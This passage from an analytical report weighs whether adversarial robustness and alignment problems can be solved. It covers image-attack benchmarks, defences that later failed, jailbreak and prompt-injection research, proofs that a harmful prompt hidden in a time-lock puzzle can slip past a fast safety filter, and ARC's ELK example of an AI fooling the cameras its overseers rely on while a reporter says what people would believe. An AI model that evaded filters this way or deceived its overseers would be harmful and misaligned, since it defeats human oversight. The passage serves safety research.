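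Two reviewers who had no part in choosing the project apply the rule. The foundation guarantees all four salaries until June 2029 whatever the test results, so that a failed monitor doesn't threaten anyone's job and nobody has to pay for a change of method.

If the problem is solvable, there is still an 11% chance that all three monitors fail and the foundation closes the project by mistake. Trying a fourth approach would cut that chance to about 5% but take three more researcher-years.

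## How much work has gone into adversarial robustness, and what has it achieved?

Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail, has a much fuller research record than the foundation's hypothetical monitors. Researchers took up the problem in its modern form in 2013 and have since published thousands of papers on it. They score much of their work on one shared test, so we can compare the effort with the results.

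### The image task

The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures that each show one of ten kinds of animal or vehicle. A picture has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The attacker may change every number by up to 8, a limit researchers write as 8/255. A person should still see the same animal or vehicle in the altered picture.

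A model is robust on a picture if it gives the right label to the original and to every altered version within the limit. If x is the picture, with its values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, y is the correct label and f is the model, then robustness requires

f(x + δ) = y for every δ whose entries all lie between −8/255 and 8/255.

Testers can't check every altered version of a picture, because there are up to 17^3072 of them even if the attacker changes pixel values only in whole steps. Instead, they search for a version that fools the model, and the model's robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which they don't find one. A published figure may be too high, because a better search could lower it, but it can't be too low. Some developers avoid this uncertainty by proving that no permitted change to a picture will fool their model, but so far this has greatly reduced accuracy. RobustBench,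 a public leaderboard for this test, lists one model with a proof covering 32% of the pictures, but the model labels only 45% of all the test pictures correctly even when they are unaltered.

The task looked like a clean test for several reasons. People rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a horse. The limit on the attacker is a number, whereas many early papers never defined a "close" picture, as the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (2022). Anyone can check a claimed failure by running the model on the altered picture. The task is also about as favourable to the defender as a security problem can be, since real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Finally, ordinary models fail completely. RobustBench's undefended model labels 94.8% of the original pictures correctly and none of the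 altered ones.

Later work found problems with the test. Some 8/255 changes do matter to a person, because they make the horse look like another animal or like nothing in particular. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that even simple software can detect almost all the changes that the standard test makes at this limit, so they would seldom succeed against a system that checked for them. Carlini complained that the limit leaves out too much, because attackers in many real settings can change an input drastically or make up a new one. He regretted not having said so when his own paper helped to establish the small-change version. A score on the test, whether poor or perfect, therefore doesn't prove whether a deployed system is secure.

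### Counting papers and researcher-years

Carlini also kept a running list of papers on adversarial examples, the field's name for inputs altered in this way. According to Waseda University's *New pages*, the list had 13,697 entries when it stopped updating in September 2025. A research group at Waseda has continued it using a classifier trained on those entries, and had added another 2,806 papers by 1 September 2026, bringing the total to about 16,500. At the recent pace of about 240 papers a month, the total would take more than five years to double.

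The list extends far beyond image classifiers to papers about poisoned training data, malware detectors, robots and chatbots. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) made a narrower count for *AutoAdvExBench* by searching almost everything posted to the arXiv preprint server in ten years. They found just over 10,000 papers that might concern adversarial examples and 1,652 that might concern defences against them. For the second figure, they chose to include some irrelevant papers rather than miss real defences. They then selected by hand 211 papers that certainly described defences, had public code and differed enough to be worth testing separately.

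*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds few papers on attack or defence from before 2016 in a sample of papers cited by surveys of AI security. After that, attack papers outnumber defence papers every year, with the largest gap in 2021. The gap appears to narrow after 2022, but this may be because surveys take time to catch up with new work. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) finds a different balance among more than 400 papers published at leading conferences over three years. About 74% of those at machine-learning venues were about defence, compared with 40% at computer-vision venues.

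To convert papers into researcher-years, we have to assume how much work each paper takes. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, mentions in passing someone who has spent "the last six months building a new defense". The table uses six person-months per paper as its middle assumption, with three as the low one and twelve as the high one.

| Papers counted | 3 months each | 6 months each | 12 months each |
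|---|---|---|---|
| All 16,500 on adversarial examples, to September 2026 | 4,100 researcher-years | 8,250 | 16,500 |
| 1,652 possible defences, ten years to early 2025 | 410 | 830 | 1,650 |
| 211 distinct defences with public code | 50 | 110 | 210 |

These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Most papers on the Waseda list have three or more authors, so counting six months of one person's work for each paper may be too low. The figures also omit attempts that failed before publication, and Carlini says journals and conferences don't accept negative results. If researchers abandoned one unpublished defence for every published one, the second row should double. But some of the 1,652 papers aren't really about defences, and many are small variations on earlier work that probably took less time.

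A separate count gives a similar estimate. Carlini reported that 50 to 100 defences had been submitted to each of the three largest machine-learning conferences in their most recent rounds. That is 150 to 300 submissions a year, although some teams must have submitted the same defence more than once. If each took one researcher six months, the total would be 75 to 150 researcher-years annually, or 750 to 1,500 over ten years at that rate.

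So roughly a thousand researcher-years have gone into defences, but this work amounts to far fewer than 1,652 independent attempts. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training, which repeatedly finds small changes to pictures that mislead the network and trains it on the altered pictures with their correct labels. The differences between variants matter to people who train models but not to someone testing the defence, and a way of defeating one variant would very probably defeat the others. In Wu's terms, they are a single approach that has had a great deal of effort.

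### Scores on the benchmark

Before 2020, each team tested its own defence in its own way, so scores were hard to compare. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a leaderboard that tests every model with the same four automated attacks, together called AutoAttack. The current version of the paper reports evaluations of more than 120 models. Croce and colleagues also invited outsiders to try stronger attacks on particular models, and the leaderboard ranks each model by its lowest score under any attack tried.

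The table shows the highest-ranked model from each year on the leaderboard for the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, as of April 2026. Ordinary accuracy is the model's score on unaltered images.

| Year | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2022 | 65.8% (no new record) | 91.6% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
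| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |
| 2025 and early 2026 | no new entry | |

These gains are real, since an undefended network scores zero, and defences no longer reduce ordinary accuracy by much. The 2018 model labelled about 8 percentage points fewer unaltered pictures correctly than RobustBench's undefended network, and the 2024 model only 1 point fewer. However, the best undefended models now label nearly every picture correctly, and the best defended models still trail them by about 6 points.

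Progress on classifying adversarially altered images has slowed. The record accuracy rose 22 points in the two years after 2018, then 8 points in the next four. The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, but this is weaker evidence that progress has stopped than it seems, because a better model appears there only if someone submits it.

Some of the later progress came from scale. The record-holders of 2018, 2023 and 2024 all used adversarial training, which takes a lot of computing because the developers have to search for misleading changes at every step. In a common version, each step takes about nine times as much computing as ordinary training. The 2023 model trained on 50 million computer-generated pictures and the 2024 model on 300 million. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, also found in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment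 Studies* (2024) that earlier teams had divided their computing badly between model size and data. Using the same amount of computing as the previous record-holder, they trained a network less than a third of the size, and it scored about one point higher.

They then fitted curves to their results to predict the effect of more computing. The predicted robust accuracy rises slowly and levels off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10^21 for the record model. Running that many operations on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would take about 3,000 years. The forecast extends the curves many orders of magnitude beyond any run the team carried out. It also assumes today's methods, so it is much better evidence about adversarial training than about the problem of adversarial robustness.

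### How well people do

To test whether people could score above 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team label the 2,629 altered pictures that their best model got wrong. Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly, the average human score is 90.5%. The three also did 25% worse on average on the altered pictures than on the originals, so the changes misled them too.

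The team judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures to be invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed what their label said. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants and the network gave the same wrong answer. Removing all the invalid pictures raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%, but it also raises the estimated human score from 90.5% to 96.5%, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Invalid pictures are therefore a reason not to expect a score of 100%, but they don't explain why the best model does worse than people.

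Three people from one laboratory are a very small sample. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attacks targeted the network's weaknesses rather than theirs. An attacker who could search for changes that fool a particular person might succeed more often.

We can use the human score to estimate the problem's tractability on the 80,000 Hours scale. The best model trailed the human score by 46 points in 2018, 25 in 2020 and 17 in 2024. If researchers produced defences at a steady rate from 2016, total effort doubled between 2020 and 2024, and that doubling closed about a third of the gap that remained in 2020. Closing a third of the gap per doubling scores about 7 out of 8, which would put adversarial robustness among the more tractable problems.

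This estimate probably overstates the return on effort. The number of papers was almost certainly growing, so effort more than doubled over those four years and each doubling yielded less than estimated. Much of the gain also came from computing, which the count of researchers leaves out. The estimate also covers only one kind of change to a picture. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that exposed 16 models to nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. On the worst case for each picture, the models did worse than random guessing. The field has made a good deal of progress against 8/255 changes, but very little toward a model that withstands any small change.

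### When others re-tested the defences

Most defences failed when other researchers re-tested them. Carlini and his co-authors count published re-tests of ten defences in 2017, eight in 2018, thirteen in 2020 and nine in 2022. More than thirty peer-reviewed defences proved ineffective.

In the 2018 study, Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three largest machine-learning conferences. The vast majority had only made the model's mistakes harder for the usual search to find, without making the model more robust. A slightly altered search found the mistakes again.

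In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) repeated the 2018 re-test on thirteen newer defences from the three conferences. Carlini wrote that he had expected defences to have "undeniably" improved. All thirteen failed, in much the same way as the 2018 group. Testing had improved in one respect, as ten of the thirteen teams had tried to break their own defence with an attack designed for it, but those attacks were too weak. Several papers had argued at length that their defence did not have the flaw that the re-test exposed.

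The four researchers defeated the thirteen defences in two months, which is two-thirds of a researcher-year even if all four worked full time. At six months apiece, the defences took six and a half researcher-years to build, about ten times as much work as breaking them.

The four chose defences that looked interesting to them, so their result doesn't give the failure rate for the whole literature. Even thirteen failures in a random sample wouldn't rule out that some published defences worked. If one in five did, thirteen chosen at random would all fail about 5% of the time. The 2018 adversarial-training model in the table above shows that some did work, since it scored 44% under the standard attacks. Carlini still supported the research, writing in his post about the thirteen failures, "I believe in this research direction."

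In a larger re-test the same year, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found the published scores too high, often by more than ten points according to *Auto-ART*. Measured accuracy can depend heavily on which attacks the tester uses. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), one defence kept 89% accuracy against one of AutoAttack's four attacks but 48% against all four together, with changes limited to 4/255.

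Even the standard attacks sometimes miss failures. A 2021 defence scored 71.3% against AutoAttack, which would have been a record by a wide margin, but a further test lowered the score to 64.2%. A 2024 defence scored 75.3%, the highest on the leaderboard, but its score is now 73.1% and it ranks second. At the bottom of the leaderboard are four defended models from 2019 and 2020 that classify fewer than 2% of altered images correctly, and major conferences had accepted the papers on two of them. A funder who counted published claims in 2019 would have greatly overestimated how fast the field was succeeding.

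Most of the older work is hard to re-test. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues tried to run the code for the 211 distinct defences in their study, they got 46 papers' code working after a few hours' effort on each. Most of the others depended on outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers stressed that this doesn't mean the papers were wrong. But the number of known failures is limited by how many defences somebody could run, and a defence that nobody has re-tested shouldn't count as a success or a failure.

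The clearest improvement has been in measurement. In 2017 each team evaluated its own work, but by the end of 2020 there was a common test that outsiders could challenge. Carlini wrote in 2022 that the field had once known nothing about what robustness meant and now at least understood it, though robustness had proved very hard to achieve.

### From pictures to language models

Bartoldson and colleagues found the lack of a strong defence on a dataset as simple as CIFAR-10 worrying because it suggests that making much larger models robust may be impractical or impossible. A chatbot can produce any text, rather than choosing among CIFAR-10's ten possible answers. Training a large language model is already very expensive, and searching for misleading inputs at every step would multiply that cost.

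Much of the newer research concerns language models. Of the 226 papers on Waseda University's list for August 2026, at least 35 mention language models, jailbreaks or prompt injection in their titles. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its developer's rules, and prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The growth of the list since 2023 is therefore a poor measure of how much effort still goes into the CIFAR-10 problem.

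The image benchmark has no direct equivalent for language models. A user can type anything, so there is no natural limit like 8/255, and people disagree more often about whether an answer breaks the rules than about whether a picture shows a horse. The share of attacks that a safeguard stops also depends on which attacks the testers tried and how many attempts they allowed. If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stops 99% of them would let at least one of a hundred through 63% of the time. The number of hours or attempts an attacker needs is therefore more informative than a percentage. One of the August papers, *Fair ASR*, re-evaluates jailbreaks under a shared budget of calls to the target model, which addresses the problem of incomparable tests, as RobustBench did for images.

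Language models may also reduce the work of re-testing. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave AI agents the papers and code for 75 image defences, 24 of which were simplified versions written for teaching. The agent that did best on the real research code defeated 21% of the defences written for research. Another defeated 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real ones. These results date from March 2025, and agents have become far more capable since. If an agent could reliably do what took four specialists two months in 2020, a team could find out whether its defence works before publishing it, and a funder could check a whole portfolio at once.

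## Does the robustness record show that the problem is intractable?

Some of the researchers who broke image defences now expect the same disappointment with language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that after a decade of work even the problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved, and that the corresponding problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate. They first posted the paper in February 2025 under a milder title, so most of its evidence dates from 2024 or earlier.

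### Why language models make the problem harder

In the image task, an attack succeeds if the model gives the wrong label, but a jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". A user who types "please repeat" followed by a dangerous recipe gets dangerous text back without exposing any real weakness.

Strong attacks are also harder to find in text. On images, software can calculate which small change to each pixel will raise the model's error most, and it finds stronger attacks than people do. Text doesn't allow such small changes because it is made of discrete words. Automated searches mostly produced gibberish, and in the studies that Rando and colleagues cite, people wrote better attacks by hand. Defenders therefore had no automatic source of strong attacks to train and test against. This part of the argument may be the most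 out of date, because AI agents can now write and revise prompts themselves.

Researchers commonly score an attack by asking another language model whether the answer is harmful. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. Companies also update their models without notice, so other teams can't repeat the test.

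Machine unlearning is a good example of how the problems have changed. The term once meant removing the influence of a single training example, and there are exact methods for doing that. With language models, developers want to remove a whole topic, such as how to make biological weapons, while keeping what the model knows about virology, and nobody can say exactly where the boundary between the two lies.

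Rando and colleagues conclude that researchers who can't make progress on a carefully limited problem have little hope with a larger, vaguer one. But a classifier in the image benchmark must label every picture it receives, whereas a company running a chatbot can refuse a request, check the answer with other software or close the user's account. The company may therefore achieve acceptable security without solving anything like the image problem. The paper's subtitle also claims more than the evidence supports. Researchers raised the best score on the image benchmark from 44% to 74%. For language models, if nobody can measure security, we can't tell whether there has been progress.

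### Replies from the optimists

Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views, including some researchers' argument that the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy versions to real attacks. Researchers could have studied an easier problem, such as jailbreaks that may only add a fixed number of words to the start of a request, but they have mostly chosen not to. If so, we should expect slow progress, and it is little evidence of whether the work is worthwhile.

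Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model should not give instructions for building a bomb in any context. But an attacker can split the request into questions that each look harmless. Companies often rely on several imperfect layers of protection. Rando and colleagues agree that this has helped users, but object that secrecy and complexity prevent outsiders from testing such systems properly.

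Finally, newer models seem harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average but think worst-case security has barely improved, since most models still produce harmful text under attack. Suppose that attempts are independent and that a safeguard that used to fail on one in 10 now fails on one in 1,000. An attacker who once needed 7 attempts for a better-than-even chance of success now needs 693. That will stop most casual users, but a program that sends 5,000 prompts will still succeed more than 99% of the time.

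Their advice depends on a paper's purpose. To warn the public about a real weakness, researchers need only demonstrate an attack with clear and immediate harm, even if nobody can define the harm precisely. To advance scientific understanding, they should study formal sub-problems in which they can measure progress and compare methods, as they did with the 8/255 limit.

### Weak testing and shared flaws

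Weak testing explains much of the disappointment before 2020, when published defences kept failing as soon as someone else attacked them, but it can't explain the slow progress since. If poor measurement had been the main obstacle, progress should have sped up once researchers had a common test and could see what worked, yet it slowed down.

Shared flaws explain more of the record. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, sort the main defences into three families: adversarial training; randomized smoothing, in which the model labels thousands of noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label; and Lipschitz networks, whose output can't change by more than their input does.

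A thousand researcher-years of work on defences amounts to about three serious attempts if we count each family of defences as one attempt. Suppose each family had a one-in-four chance of solving the problem if it is solvable. Even if all three had failed completely, a 50% belief that the problem is impossible would rise only to 70%. In fact, each family gives some protection, so none has failed completely.

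Prach and Lampert point to a study in which networks with very different memory and computing needs reached similar robust accuracy, and they suggest that a more fundamental barrier is responsible. But these were all Lipschitz networks, so the result may show only the limit of that family. In Prach and Lampert's own, more informative experiment, a single Lipschitz design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% provable robust accuracy, depending on the training objective. The design can therefore learn to recognise the pictures, and the difficulty lies in learning to do so robustly.

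### A poor stand-in for real attacks

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the assumptions behind this research. According to Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their paper, they couldn't find a convincing real attack that required an invisible change. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can hang a branch in front of it. Limits on pixel changes also poorly reflect what people notice, because shifting a whole picture slightly to one side is hard to see but changes many pixels a lot. In one experiment the post quotes, choosing the worst of ten random shifts and rotations cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 72%.

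These objections mean that a perfect score would have shown less than many papers implied. They don't explain why nobody has achieved one, because limiting attackers to small changes doesn't make the defender's task harder. Some altered pictures no longer match their labels, but that explains only part of the shortfall, since people still score about 17 points above the best model.

### Does a robust classifier exist?

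*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier. A robust classifier may not exist. Finding one may take too much data, or too much computation even when there is enough data. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet, in which case there is no barrier.

The argument that no classifier can be both robust and accurate usually rests on a trade-off between the two. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. Each input contains one strong clue, which is occasionally wrong, and many weak clues that each lean slightly towards the right label. A classifier that adds up the weak clues can be almost perfectly accurate, but an attacker who shifts every clue slightly can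 make all the weak ones lean the wrong way. A classifier that uses only the strong clue withstands the attack but makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

Image classes don't seem to overlap in this way. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between CIFAR-10 training pictures with different labels. On the pixel scale of 0 to 255, even the closest pair differ by 54 in at least one value, and the attacker may change each value by only 8. They proved that when classes are this far apart, a classifier that gives each picture the label of the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

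That classifier needs to know every possible member of each class, so the proof shows that a solution exists without showing how to learn it. The proof also assumes that the pictures in the collection are representative of all pictures. An altered horse can look like a deer to a person even if no photograph of a deer in the collection is close to it, as the invalid pictures found by Bartoldson and colleagues show.

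Later theory also suggests that the trade-off isn't severe for a flexible enough classifier. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two classes and place no limit on the classifier's complexity. They bound the gap between the best robust classifier's boundary and the ideal boundary. The gap is at most proportional to the attack size if the ideal boundary is smooth, and to the square root of the attack size if it has corners. Earlier trade-off proofs they discuss concerned simple linear classifiers.

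Learning from limited data is harder. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves that, for a range of attack sizes, no method can learn at the best possible rate for both ordinary and robust accuracy at once. The result is for the worst case over a broad class of problems, so it doesn't show how large the trade-off is for photographs.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a model's robust error into ordinary mistakes and mistakes on pictures it labels correctly until someone alters them. For the record model of 2024, these are about 6% and 20% of the test pictures, so most of the remaining error comes from correct answers that change when the picture is altered.

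### Is there enough data?

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of data, each scattered in a bell-shaped pattern around its own central point. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy. Learning a robust classifier takes roughly √d times as many examples, whatever the algorithm, where d is the number of values in each input. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so the factor would be about 55, ignoring constants. But when they replaced the bell-shaped data with values that are all +1 or −1, a simple rounding step removed the extra requirement, so the need for more data depends on what the data look like.

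Prach and Lampert constructed a much worse case. Each input is a string of values that are +1 or −1, followed by one tiny number whose sign gives the label. An ordinary classifier can read the tiny number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn which label belongs to each string, and the labels follow no pattern. There are about 4.2 million possible strings of 22 values, so 50,000 training examples cover only about 1% of them, and without the tiny number any method can only guess the labels of the rest.

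This result seems to conflict with a theorem by Bubeck and colleagues that if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing. Their theorem assumes that the number of candidate classifiers grows at most exponentially with input size, but the number of Prach and Lampert's lookup tables grows much faster. If photographs have a regular structure, as seems likely, Bubeck and colleagues' theorem is the better guide.

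On CIFAR-10 itself, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training data added about 5 points of provable robust accuracy, under a stricter limit on the attacker than 8/255. At that rate, going from 62% to 90% would take about six doublings, or 3.2 million pictures, but Prach and Lampert expect the gains to shrink at high scores. They also removed the 512 strongest patterns of variation from the pictures, leaving about 2% of the variation, and an ordinary network still reached 85% accuracy on what remained. Ordinary networks can evidently use faint signals that an attacker can erase, like the tiny number in the constructed example.

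### Is there enough computing power?

Bubeck and colleagues' main result concerns a task that an ordinary learner can master quickly and for which a few examples contain enough information to learn a robust classifier. But any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data, as most standard methods do, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the input to learn one. They designed the task to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising animals is hard in the same way. Computing limits may also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) describes another specially constructed task, on which successful attacks exist but an attacker with realistic computing power can't find them.

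Scaling studies measure how much computing robustness requires on real images. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 models on CIFAR-10 and found that robust accuracy grew in proportion to computing raised to the power of 0.01. At that rate, ten times as much computing multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise a score of 60% to about 61.4%. Going from 60% to 90% would take about 10^17 times as much computing.

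That last figure is unreliable because the published exponent is rounded, and values between 0.005 and 0.015 give anything from 10^12 to 10^35. Bartoldson and colleagues, who scaled up the data along with the models, estimated that human-level accuracy would take about a billion times the compute of the record run. Both estimates rule out reaching human level by scaling today's form of adversarial training, but not by a more efficient method.

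It is less clear whether scale makes language models more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and notes that many attacks also improve with more computing power. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that giving a model more computing power when it answers can make it much more robust, provided its training has prepared it to use that power. The experiments mostly used small models that handle both images and text. The paper also cites a finding that extra reasoning can increase the danger if attackers can read that reasoning.

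### Can a filter keep a model safe?

Because it is difficult to make a model robust, many developers put a filter in front of it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved limits on this approach. Its main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computing to open. An attacker hides a harmful request in the puzzle and disguises it as an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and obey, but a filter that runs much faster than the model can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

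The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure and that the filter has no access to the model's internals. It also requires a model specially built to search for puzzles and follow the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that people had considered a theoretical edge case.

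Ball and colleagues also proved that some harmful answers can look the same as safe ones to any efficient filter, even one that runs for longer than the model. The proof applies only when the harm isn't evident from the text, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. Bomb recipes are easier to filter because the harm is evident from the text.

These theorems rule out a general guarantee from an outside filter, but they don't show how often a filter will fail on a model that nobody designed to defeat it. A developer can try to avoid the conditions of the main theorem by giving the filter access to the model's internal activity or as much computing power as the model has. However, Ball and colleagues point out that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need to be aligned.

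### Which part is intractable?

Robustness to small changes in images shouldn't be called intractable. People do much better than the best models, no theorem rules out a classifier that matches them, and models' scores have risen. The large amount of work is weak evidence of a barrier, because researchers spent much of it on defences that nobody had tested properly and most of the rest on variants of a few ideas. The slowdown since 2020 is better evidence, but mainly against adversarial training. Reaching human level with that method alone is intractable in practice, unless someone makes it vastly more efficient.

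If the cryptographic assumption holds, no outside filter that takes little compute can be guaranteed to catch every harmful prompt to every language model. But failed attempts to make a chatbot safe against every possible prompt don't show that it can't be done, because nobody has defined success precisely enough. A company may also only need to make attacks slow and expensive.

A funder who takes the advice to work on formal sub-problems should still choose them carefully. The 8/255 task was formal, easy to test and open to everyone, but solving it would have protected few real systems. A better task might be to defend a fixed, public model against an attacker who gets 1,000 automated attempts to extract one of 50 specified pieces of information. Researchers could measure progress, and a good defence would be useful even if it didn't stop every attack.

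## What does a counterexample prove in worst-case alignment research?

Researchers attacked image defences and showed that they failed. Some alignment theorists instead reject a method as soon as someone can describe a plausible situation in which it would fail. This lets them assess many more methods, but the rejections are harder to interpret because nobody has tried most of the methods on a real system.

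The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, applied this worst-case standard to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer.

### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* with an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that only an AI can operate it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video people rate highest.

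Some actions lead to a video that still shows the diamond after it is gone, such as putting a fake on the pedestal or feeding the camera a false picture. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that fools all of them. But the predictor can't forecast that the camera will keep showing a diamond after a fake replaces the real one unless its calculations somehow take the swap into account. In that sense the AI has the information its owner needs, although the video doesn't show it.

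ARC proposes training a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A good reporter would be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's representation of the room into human terms. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which answers with its prediction of what a person would conclude from the video. If a thief has left a perfect fake, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Wherever people can see what happened, the two give the same answers, so the owner can't tell from those answers which one she has.

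### A round of the game

In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) describes alternating between thinking of an alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. Christiano and colleagues present this as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes how the predictor might work internally and how people might answer questions about the same scene. The builder says which reporter he hopes to get in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that the training could produce instead. The builder can still argue that the breaker's case is impossible, but if he fails, he needs a new strategy.

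The builder starts with the obvious strategy of training the reporter on easy scenes, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can be sure what happened. He hopes the reporter will also answer honestly about scenes that nobody can judge.

The breaker supposes that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities, but with different networks. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". A direct translator would find the diamond among those points and set the human variable to match. A human simulator would use only the video and the actions to work out what someone with the human network would believe. Both answer every easy question correctly,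 so nothing in the training data favours the direct translator, and the breaker wins.

The builder adds training scenes that fool people. A trusted employee operates the vault and tries to trick a colleague who is watching the video. The employee then supplies the correct answers, since he knows what he did. ARC imagines that the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The employee thinks of three and exploits one. If his colleague also thinks of three at random, she checks the right one only 3% of the time and otherwise sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies her will get many training scenes wrong, so the training now favours the direct translator.

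The breaker responds with a better human simulator. This reporter draws the best conclusions that anyone with human knowledge could draw from the video, so it checks all 100 weaknesses, whereas the earlier simulator copied a colleague who checks three. Humans can understand any trick that the employee can invent, so this reporter does as well as the direct translator on the new scenes too. It fails later, when a more capable AI exploits an effect in the camera's transistors that no human knows about.

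The builder can try to close this gap by having AI assistants teach people new science. The breaker replies that a neural network may learn facts about the world through training with much less computing than any process people can follow. This is a problem for the builder because ARC wants a solution that takes only slightly more computing than ordinary training, so that developers have little reason to skip it.

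Finally, the builder suggests that people adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. But that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber, and then people can't use it to answer the question. ARC calls the task of matching an AI's concepts to human ones ontology identification, and considers it a crucial part of ELK.

### Which counterexamples count

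To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it has the information to give a better one. Swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, because nobody would dispute that the original is gone. Replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, because people could disagree about whether it is still the same diamond. ARC has no general definition of what it means for a model to know something, so it relies on cases clear enough not to need one, such as a model that correctly predicts all the visible effects of a theft while denying the theft.

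The breaker's story can be very unlikely, but it has to be consistent with itself and with what we know about the world. Christiano once imagined an AI that predicts by simulating physics in complete detail, but the computer would have had to simulate itself, so he rebuilt the story around a less detailed model. The builder can't win just by saying that real neural networks aren't Bayes nets. Christiano doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complicated reasoning, because he knows of no method that needs complexity to succeed.

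ARC also chooses to set some failures aside. It mostly ignores mistakes in the human answers, although a human simulator would reproduce those mistakes and so have an advantage. It ignores reporters that behave well until a certain year and then answer "banana" to everything, because it expects ordinary techniques for keeping models simple to prevent them.

Even with these rules, whether the breaker has succeeded is partly a matter of judgment. When Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is good enough, Christiano replied that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible". They also discussed a generic story that seems to defeat every method, in which the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and then the circumstance arises. Christiano said that he starts from stories like this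 but wants to know what the rule is and why it would lead to disaster. These details matter because a story that defeats every method in the same way gives no information about the method in question.

### Why ARC doesn't wait for experiments

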